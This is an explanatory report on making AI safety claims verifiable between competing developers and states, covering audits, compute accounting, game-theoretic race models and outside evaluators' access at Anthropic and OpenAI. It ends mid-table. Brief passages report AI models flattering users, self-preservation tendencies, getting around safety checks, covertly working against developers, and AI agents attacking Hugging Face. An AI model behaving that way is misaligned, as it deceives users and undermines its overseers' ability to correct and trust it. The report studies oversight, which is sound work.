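# Verifiable Claims About AI Systems Between Competing Developers and States

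## What is a verifiable claim about an AI system?

A verifiable claim about an AI system is a statement precise enough that someone other than its maker can test it against evidence. AI developers often say that a model is safe, that it keeps users' data private, or that staff tested it for dangerous abilities before release. Governments may one day have to make similar statements to one another if they sign agreements that limit how they build or use AI. Most people who hear such statements cannot look inside the organisation that makes them, and a competitor who doubts one usually has no way to check it.

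*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was written by a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It observes that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, none of them binding, and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer's conduct matched its principles. The paper proposes ways to change this and organises the problem around questions that different people might ask. A user might want to know whether a translation service protects confidential documents. A regulator might need to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, and an academic might want to study large systems without industry's computing resources. A developer might want to verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners to gain an advantage. OpenAI, where several of the researchers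 worked, repeated these questions in its summary of the paper and said it would look to adopt several of the proposals.

The developer's question is the hardest of these. A customer can refuse to buy and a regulator can often demand documents, but a competitor can do neither. It would also benefit from almost anything it learned while checking the claim.

### From "our model is safe" to something testable

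Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. They do not mean formal verification, in which computer scientists try to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Evidence about AI development usually makes a claim more or less likely, and the certainty it can give varies by claim.

"Our model is safe" does not meet the definition because it doesn't specify who will use the model, for what, or how much harm is tolerable, so nobody can name an observation that would refute it. The claims in the table below are narrower. The training run in the second row is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Developers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the figure of 10²⁶ is only an illustration. A cluster is a group of linked chips in a data centre.

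| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a named test on this model before release | Dated test logs, and a digital fingerprint that ties them to the released model | Logs that postdate the release or belong to another model | Whether the test was any good, and what the developer did about the result |
| No training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP | Records of chips, running time and workloads | One run above the limit, or several "separate" runs that were really one | Whether a smaller run produced a dangerous model |
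| This cluster serves only an approved model | Signed reports from the chips about the software they are running | Any other model running on those chips | What happens on other clusters |

The last column shows what is lost by making each claim precise. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that the general ones are usually what society cares about. A developer could make all three claims truthfully and still release a harmful system.

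"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) borrows a partial remedy from safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and defence. Under the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, an engineer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and writes down the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The engineer records anything without support as an assumption. For the claim "this model was fit for release", the subclaims might cover which tests the developer ran, how the model scored, and which safeguards the released version had. A sceptic can then say exactly which step they reject. "The tests cover the dangers that matter" would probably remain a contested assumption.

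Verifying a claim also involves three roles: someone makes the claim, someone checks the evidence for it, and someone receives the verdict. In the example of the training limit, a developer makes the claim, an auditor checks the developer's chip records, and a rival developer receives the verdict. One party can fill two roles. If the developer checks its own claim, the result is a self-assessment, which the rival has little reason to believe. If the rival does the checking, it will believe what it finds, but the developer has to open its records to the party it most wants to keep out.

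To verify a claim, another party gathers evidence and judges whether the claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for training compute (the processing power that a training run uses). It distinguishes this from evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation behind it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The difference matters between rivals because a checker can correctly confirm a claim without giving the recipient confidence in it. The recipient may suspect that the checker is partial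 or saw only what the developer chose to show.

### The ten mechanisms of 2020

Brundage and colleagues recommended work on ten mechanisms in 2020, and sorted them into institutions, software and hardware.

The institutional mechanisms are third-party audits; red team exercises, in which people attack a system as an adversary would; bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety faults; and shared reports of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. The software mechanisms are audit trails, which record how developers built and ran a system; interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs; and privacy-preserving machine learning, techniques for training or running models while protecting the underlying data. The hardware mechanisms are security features for AI chips, precise measurement of a project's compute use, and publicly funded compute for academics, so that people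 with no financial stake can check what industry reports.

Many of these help a developer find its own faults or answer the public, but are less useful to a competitor. A rival cannot tell whether a company's internal red team is excellent or only for show. Interpretability would help greatly if it worked well enough, because a checker could then examine the model itself. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), current techniques cannot reliably verify the inner workings of the most advanced systems to other parties.

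Audits, compute accounting and hardware evidence suit rivals better. An auditor can read confidential material that a competitor must not see, and report only a conclusion. Compute accounting checks a party's chips and their running time against the work it says they did. It starts from chips because inspectors can count them, whereas code and data are easily copied. Hardware evidence, such as a signed record from a chip of the software it is running, reduces the need for a trusted person. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds it particularly attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor.

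The methods also support one another. An auditor who knows how much compute a developer owns might notice that the audited project used only part of it, and ask about the rest. In 2020 this combined use was mostly an aspiration. The recommendations were for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits, and for at least one laboratory to try detailed compute measurement on a single project.

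### Race dynamics

Race dynamics give competitors a particular reason to want such evidence. The term refers to the pressure on them to cut safety or move faster because they fear that rivals will. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this pressure builds among companies. Careful development takes time and money because it requires testing, research into social effects and sometimes abandoning a project. Suppose several companies are working on similar systems, and each would rather finish first than second and second than third. If one company trims its safety work to gain speed, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have a reason to trim too. Once all of them have done so, their expected places are roughly what they would have been if none had, but their systems are riskier. This is a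 collective action problem because every company would prefer that all of them keep up their safety work, but each expects to do better by cutting its own.

The argument in *The Role of Cooperation* explicitly assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. This may be false of AI, since latecomers in many industries do well by copying the leader and learning from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues say they are analyzing the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from launching early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. The strength of the pressure to neglect safety therefore depends on law as well as competition.

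OpenAI shares the academics' worry. Its Charter, cited in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern that the late stages of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. States face a similar problem. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state that takes precautions alone weakens its own AI industry and may still be harmed by other states' systems.

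Verification can affect a race between AI companies by changing what they expect of one another. Askell and colleagues note that a race can start without companies knowing what their rivals spend on safety, because they can act on what they expect their rivals to spend. A developer might gladly test a model for two more months if it were sure that its competitors were doing the same, but release it early because it suspects that they are not. Good evidence of the competitors' testing would remove that reason for haste. Whether this would be enough to delay the release depends on how much the developer stands to gain by winning and lose by falling behind. The developers would still compete, since a shared minimum of safety work leaves them free to outdo each other in research.

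A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe, and evidence is one way to give them that reason. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat commitment as one of the main capabilities that cooperation requires, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. Their example is a driver who wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver may make room only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the lane. But they caution that people can use cooperative abilities to exclude others, and that some of these abilities are closely related to coercion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitment "dual-use" because it can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. Someone who can make believable promises can often make believable threats too. Two leading developers who could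 prove claims to each other might use that ability to maintain a safety standard, or to shut out a third developer.

### Compliance information and capability information

Evidence about whether a party kept to a rule or safety practice (compliance information) often also shows how advanced its systems, methods or resources are (capability information). A rival can use capability information to work out how far ahead or behind each party is.

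If a developer hands its full compute records to a competitor to show that it kept to the 10²⁶ FLOP limit, the competitor also learns how large the biggest run was, how many chips the developer used and how often it trains. An auditor who reports only "no run exceeded the limit" reveals very little beyond compliance. Similarly, a developer can confirm its conduct by showing that a safety test took place, without disclosing the score, which may reveal how good the model is.

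Compliance information can't always be separated from capability information. If a rule caps the number of chips, an exact chip count is both. Even a bare "yes, the developer complied" can reveal something about capability. A competitor that has seen the developer's impressive new model, and then hears that the developer stayed under the limit, learns that such a model is possible with less compute than it may have thought.

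The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one actor that another is following the rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, hopes that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more guarded, describing a "transparency-security tradeoff" that is most acute where basic facts such as the location or capacity of computers could leak other strategically sensitive information. Yet the board also counts greater transparency about AI capacities as a benefit of verification, because it might reduce the risk of escalation or an arms race. That benefit can't be taken for granted, since in some formal models of AI races, information about capabilities increases the danger.

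### Developers and states as rivals

Companies that compete within one country already have several ways to check claims and deter false ones. Courts can hear cases about broken contracts or false statements to customers. Staff who change jobs know a fair amount about how their old employer worked, which makes a large lie risky to maintain. Competitors can also use the same auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, argues that auditors who work with several companies can compare them and spread good practice. It also notes that companies routinely open confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested AI models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. However, competition law restricts what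 rival companies may tell each other directly.

No outside authority can force a state to honour an arms control agreement (Brundage and colleagues, 2020), so states rely mainly on reciprocity. A state that breaks the agreement can expect others to do the same. When compliance is difficult to check, a state may assume that its rivals are secretly cheating and begin to cheat itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well states can determine whether others comply.

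States also keep stricter secrecy than developers do, and they have stronger means of breaking it. Their intelligence services can collect evidence without anyone's permission, which helps them check their rivals, but can also exploit any access an inspection gives them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data, is probably not secure against every attack a state could make.

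The United States and China matter far more than other states. A UN scientific panel found that about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers is under American control and roughly 15 per cent is under Chinese control, and that companies headquartered in the two countries build most of the frontier models (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Competing American and Chinese developers are therefore in the position of rival states. They cannot count on a court that both would obey, and either government may treat its own company's methods as a national secret.

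## When does checking a rival make restraint rational?

Evidence that a rival is being careful will slow a developer down only if the developer would then prefer to be careful too. It might instead prefer to rush and take advantage of the rival's caution. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents these preferences as payoffs for each possible outcome: both are careful, both rush, or one rushes while the other is careful. The payoffs in the two tables below are illustrative. In each cell, developer A's payoff comes first and developer B's second.

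### When each side would match the other's care

The best case for verification rests on the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, care earns A 4 and rushing earns it 3. If A expects B to rush, care earns 0 and rushing earns 2. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer does best by matching the other. Both would prefer that both be careful, but they can end up rushing simply because each suspects the other will.

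Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is then worth 4p to A on average, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A does better by being careful only if p is above 2/3. If A thinks B is equally likely to rush or be careful, p is 1/2 and A will rush.

Now suppose an auditor examines B, and the audit passes 95% of careful developers and 30% of rushing ones, whose shortcuts the auditor misses. Out of 200 developers, half of them careful, 95 careful ones and 30 rushing ones would pass. A pass therefore raises A's belief that B is careful from 50% to 76% (95 out of 125), and A becomes careful too. If the audit instead passed 60% of rushing developers, a pass would raise A's belief only to 61% (95 out of 155), and the race would continue.

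The audit's usefulness to A depends on the ratio of careful developers' pass rate to rushing developers' pass rate. If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be careful or rushing, that ratio must be at least two to one. If A initially gives B only a one-in-four chance of being careful, it must be at least six to one.

Auditing only B may not be enough, because B is making the same calculation about A. B may rush even after passing its audit if it has no evidence that A is careful. Both developers have to be audited, and each has to know that the other has seen the results.

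Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They distinguish verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged, from a commitment device, which changes them so that a party does better by cooperating. Under verification, each state would still race if the other raced, but neither has a reason to start, because the other would see it and respond. They conclude that verification can work even if it is far from perfect, since a state's confidence in its rival only has to pass some threshold below certainty.

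That threshold can still be high. In one of their examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If the American government regards these two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. It would change its decision only if evidence brought the 20% below 10%, making it more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman expect states to need less certainty once they also count the danger of war and of a small group seizing power at home.

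Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and all five have a place in the assurance game. High trust is the probability p, which an audit can raise. The other four are payoffs:

- a large shared gain when everyone cooperates
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small advantage for one that defects alone
- a large shared loss when everyone defects

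Changing any one payoff in the table above by one point, in the direction that favors care, lowers the required belief from 2/3 to 1/2. A developer that starts from even odds would then be willing to take care without any audit. Askell and colleagues therefore propose that companies collaborate on shared research and have stronger incentives to meet safety standards, in addition to opening AI development to oversight.

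### When rushing pays whatever the rival does

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. A perfect audit of B would not change A's choice, because A earns more by rushing whether B passes or fails. Both developers end up with 2, although both would have earned 3 if they had been careful.

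Verification can help if the developers face this choice repeatedly and respond to what they find. Suppose they receive the payoffs in the table each month, and each developer multiplies a payoff by a discount factor d for every month it has to wait. The factor covers impatience and the chance that the race will be over by then. Both developers start out careful. If one secretly rushes, the other finds out after L months and rushes from then on.

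A developer that stays careful earns 3 a month. One that cheats earns 4 a month until its rival finds out, and 2 a month afterwards. If discovery takes L months and each month counts d times as much as the one before, the months before discovery carry a share 1 − d^L of the total discounted weight. Cheating is then worth an average of 4(1 − d^L) + 2d^L, or 4 − 2d^L, a month. Restraint holds if this is no more than 3, so d^L must be at least 1/2. The rival must therefore discover the cheating within about six months if d = 0.9, or about three if d = 0.8.

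If the developers are perfectly patient, and d reflects only the chance that the race continues, these values describe races with expected lengths of ten and five months. Detection must be faster when a race may end soon. Askell and colleagues make the related point that rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, which would weaken the reasons to cooperate. They also note that AI may have no finish line, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead and have more chances to respond to each other.

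*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyzes the same problem in terms of how much a state would improve its chance of winning by being the first to break an agreement. If rivals could verify compliance almost in real time, a state that cheated might have only a few hours to do something decisive.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a fuller version in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI and pay for monitoring. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but only 1.0 if the rival discovers the advance and restarts its own programme. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. That removes the temptation to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68%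 of the time.

In Gan's example, the agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. The follower is six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. After one year of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, so the countries must buy more monitoring to deter cheating. By month 18.9 this monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. If restarting takes two months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

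Close rivals have even less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, not estimates, so the dates aren't forecasts. The response time shrinks whatever the payoffs, as long as compute keeps growing while capability stands still.

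### Races with a prize at the end

Losing future monthly payoffs may not deter a developer that expects to win the race first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this case. Players need W rounds of work to win a large prize B. In each round, a safe player pays a cost c and advances at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids the cost and advances at a higher speed s, but a player that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a disaster that destroys its winnings. The players also divide a smaller benefit b each round. In any given round, outsiders discover an unsafe player's conduct with probability p_fo, and that player loses its benefit for the round. Players tend to copy those who do well, so successful strategies spread.

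The effect of monitoring depends on the length of the race. Han and colleagues typically set c at 1, b at 4, s at 1.5 and the prize B at 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, an unsafe player that beats a safe one and avoids disaster earns an average of 150 per round from the prize. Two safe players share the prize and average 50 each. Discovery reduces the lone unsafe player's payoff by at most 2.4 per round, so even certain discovery makes almost no difference.

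Han and colleagues find that in such short races the players are collectively better off being safe when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% with these values. But safe play spreads only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between these two thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though all the players would gain from safety. Neither threshold depends on the probability of discovery, and taking away an unsafe player's benefit in every later round doesn't change the result. For checking to encourage safety in a short race, a finding would have to threaten the prize, perhaps by preventing the developer from releasing the system it had rushed to build.

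In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only about a hundredth of a point per round, so monitoring determines whether restraint is rational. Two safe players earn 1 point each per round, while a player that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 2.4 if nobody finds out. If there is no risk of disaster, cutting corners earns less than playing safe once the chance of discovery exceeds about 58%. With a 40% risk of disaster, that threshold falls to about 31%.

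Han and colleagues find that when disaster is unlikely in this model, strict monitoring holds players back from risks that would make them better off. However, they measure welfare by the players' average payoff, so harm to the wider public would count against that conclusion. Some players in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. These players always know what their rival did, which is much of what verification would have to establish in real life.

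The number of competitors and the connections between them also matter. Han and colleagues find that adding competitors to a short race widens the range of risks over which safety would be better for everyone but fails to spread. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players in networks. Unsafe play becomes much less common when a few players have many more connections than the rest, because the others imitate those few. Arranging the players in a regular grid has almost no effect. This result suggests that inspectors could concentrate on a few influential companies, although it is less useful when the race has only two or three developers.

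### Which game do AI developers play?

The case for verification is much stronger if AI development is an assurance game, and researchers disagree about whether it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with a positive weight on the rival's capability for the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down to improve safety loses security on this measure whatever its rival does. But the measure counts only capability, so it cannot represent a state that would give up some speed to avoid a shared disaster.

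Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they include the shared disaster in each state's payoffs. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Under those assumptions, a race could lead to war or an uncontrollable system, so each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it expected the other to hold back. They take these assumptions from people who favour racing, without trying to prove them, to show that the argument for racing is self-defeating.

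*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), helps show where the disagreement lies. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The states then face a prisoner's dilemma if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From there up to about 8.9 times, they face an assurance game, and above that both pause regardless of what the other does. Verification is most useful in the middle range.

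When one state is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that case, evidence about the other side's conduct changes neither decision.

In other work, too, the answer depends on how the parties see the danger. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both games in one model that includes states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

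Two developers can also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for adopting safe practices. A company might gladly run a costly safety test if its competitors did too, but keep training even if they paused. The collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe can take either form.

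Monitoring might also reduce the pressure to race by showing how far behind a rival is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy artificial general intelligence for a long time. But this monitoring must provide information about the rival's capabilities, so it could also reveal that the rival is close and give the leader a reason to hurry.

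### False alarms and the power to respond

A careful developer can still fail an audit. If careful developers have a 95% chance of passing each monthly audit, and the results are independent, a developer that is careful all year has a 46% chance of failing at least once. A rival that responds to any failure by permanently abandoning restraint would probably restart the race within a couple of years, even if nobody had cheated.

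The rival could wait for two failures in a row before responding, which would cut the chance of a false alarm over the year to below 3%. But if the audit catches 70% of rushing developers each month, the rival would need about three and a half months on average to detect real cheating, compared with a month and a half if it responds to the first failure. A short race may not leave time for this. A follow-up inspection after the first failure could reduce the delay if the developer had agreed to it in advance. Gan avoids this trade-off by assuming that every report of cheating is true.

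Someone also has to be able and willing to act on a true report. Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement on superintelligence would need little enforcement, because a state that trusted its rival would not want to cheat. That holds only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the threat of a response deters cheating, and a competitor too far behind to win can't threaten much by speeding up.

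Even a strong rival may be unwilling to respond to cheating. In Gan's main example, a leader that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so the follower has reason to believe that it would restart. In Gan's much more dangerous scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they almost immediately become unwilling to pay for the monitoring.

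## What can an outside auditor tell a developer's rivals?

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the developer's systems or practices and writes a report. The developer has usually had a chance to remove passages before competitors read it. A competitor therefore has to judge how much the auditor saw and how freely it could write, as well as what it concluded. Game-theory models usually simplify the audit to a pass or a fail.

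### From private records to a published verdict

An audit begins with an agreement on its scope. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. Confirmatory assessments check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, while robustness assessments use independent methods. Once the scope is agreed, the developer gives the auditor access, and the auditor runs tests, interviews staff and writes a draft. The developer asks for redactions before a public version appears.

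Between August and November 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

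Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of Anthropic's speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster.

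Competitors who read the result learned METR's conclusion but couldn't retrace most of its reasoning, so they had to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's word. The conclusion also gave them capability information, in the form of an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

### What each kind of access supports

| Auditor's access | Claims it can support | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
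| The released model | How the model behaves on the auditor's tests, with the safeguards that customers meet | How the developer trained it, and what the developer runs internally |
| Unreleased models, and versions without safeguards | Whether the developer's strongest system has a dangerous ability | What the developer does about the results |
| Training and monitoring records | What a training run rewarded, and which faults the developer's own monitoring flagged | Runs outside the agreed scope, and events that nobody recorded |
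| Staff and internal discussions | Whether people follow the written policies, and where the records are incomplete | Recollections and opinions that no document confirms |

Anyone can test a released model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that METR evaluated without the company's involvement. Competitors can do the same. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on the other's models by agreement, and both published their findings (OpenAI, 2025).

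According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them good at prioritizing conflicting instructions correctly and keeping hidden instructions secret. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They often declined to answer when they might have been wrong, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and invented more facts.

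Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to get around safety checks. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini similar to its own models but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models other than o3, and possibly all of them, flattered users to some degree.

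The exercise left out GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model. The companies tested only models that were already on sale, so neither had to show the other an unreleased system. Each chose its own tests, and OpenAI cautioned against reading the results as a safety ranking. The same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. A developer that relies on testing its rival's products can lose that source of evidence whenever the rival closes its account.

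A developer's strongest system may not be publicly available. Anthropic had already published an estimate that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR could include new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The newsletter thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

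The timing of access matters too. The UK AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI then reported that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and confirmed the fix in its own testing campaigns. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the version that customers received.

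Interviews with staff can direct an auditor to things missing from the records, but staff beliefs are weak evidence of the facts. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

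### How far the auditor takes the developer's word

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), grades audits by how much confidence they can give, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper came out. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

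They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception large enough to matter. Two states that suspect each other of cheating would probably need something close to AAL-4, since a government has the means to fabricate records. Two companies might settle for AAL-2 if they thought lawsuits and leaks by employees would make a large deception too risky.

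Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions are no longer met. When restraint between rivals depends on discovering cheating within a few months, an annual audit comes too late. Continuous monitoring or a fresh review after each major change would be more useful.

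### Employee-level access at Anthropic

The leading developers began promising outside evaluators deeper access in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer for an extended period, with access to internal systems and staff. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

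But in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of October 5, partly because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

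Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

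Accounts of the restrictions differ. Reuters reports that METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of a model). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists the same three as things that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters if a safety claim depends on the architecture, because METR could vouch for a design without describing it but would need to have seen it.

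Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may contest. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or publish.

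Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather have evaluators study that material and publish reasoned conclusions. These terms are much better for a competitor than those of an ordinary pre-release test, because the competitor would learn of most unfavourable findings and would usually know when Anthropic had removed something important.

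The heavy redactions in METR's study of research speed show how much Anthropic will remove when it has a broad right to do so. But McCandlish described the study as separate from the new embedded programme, so the redactions don't show how the October terms will work.

### OpenAI's November pilot

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each covering its own subject. The newsletter thezvi reproduces much of their announcements.

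| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
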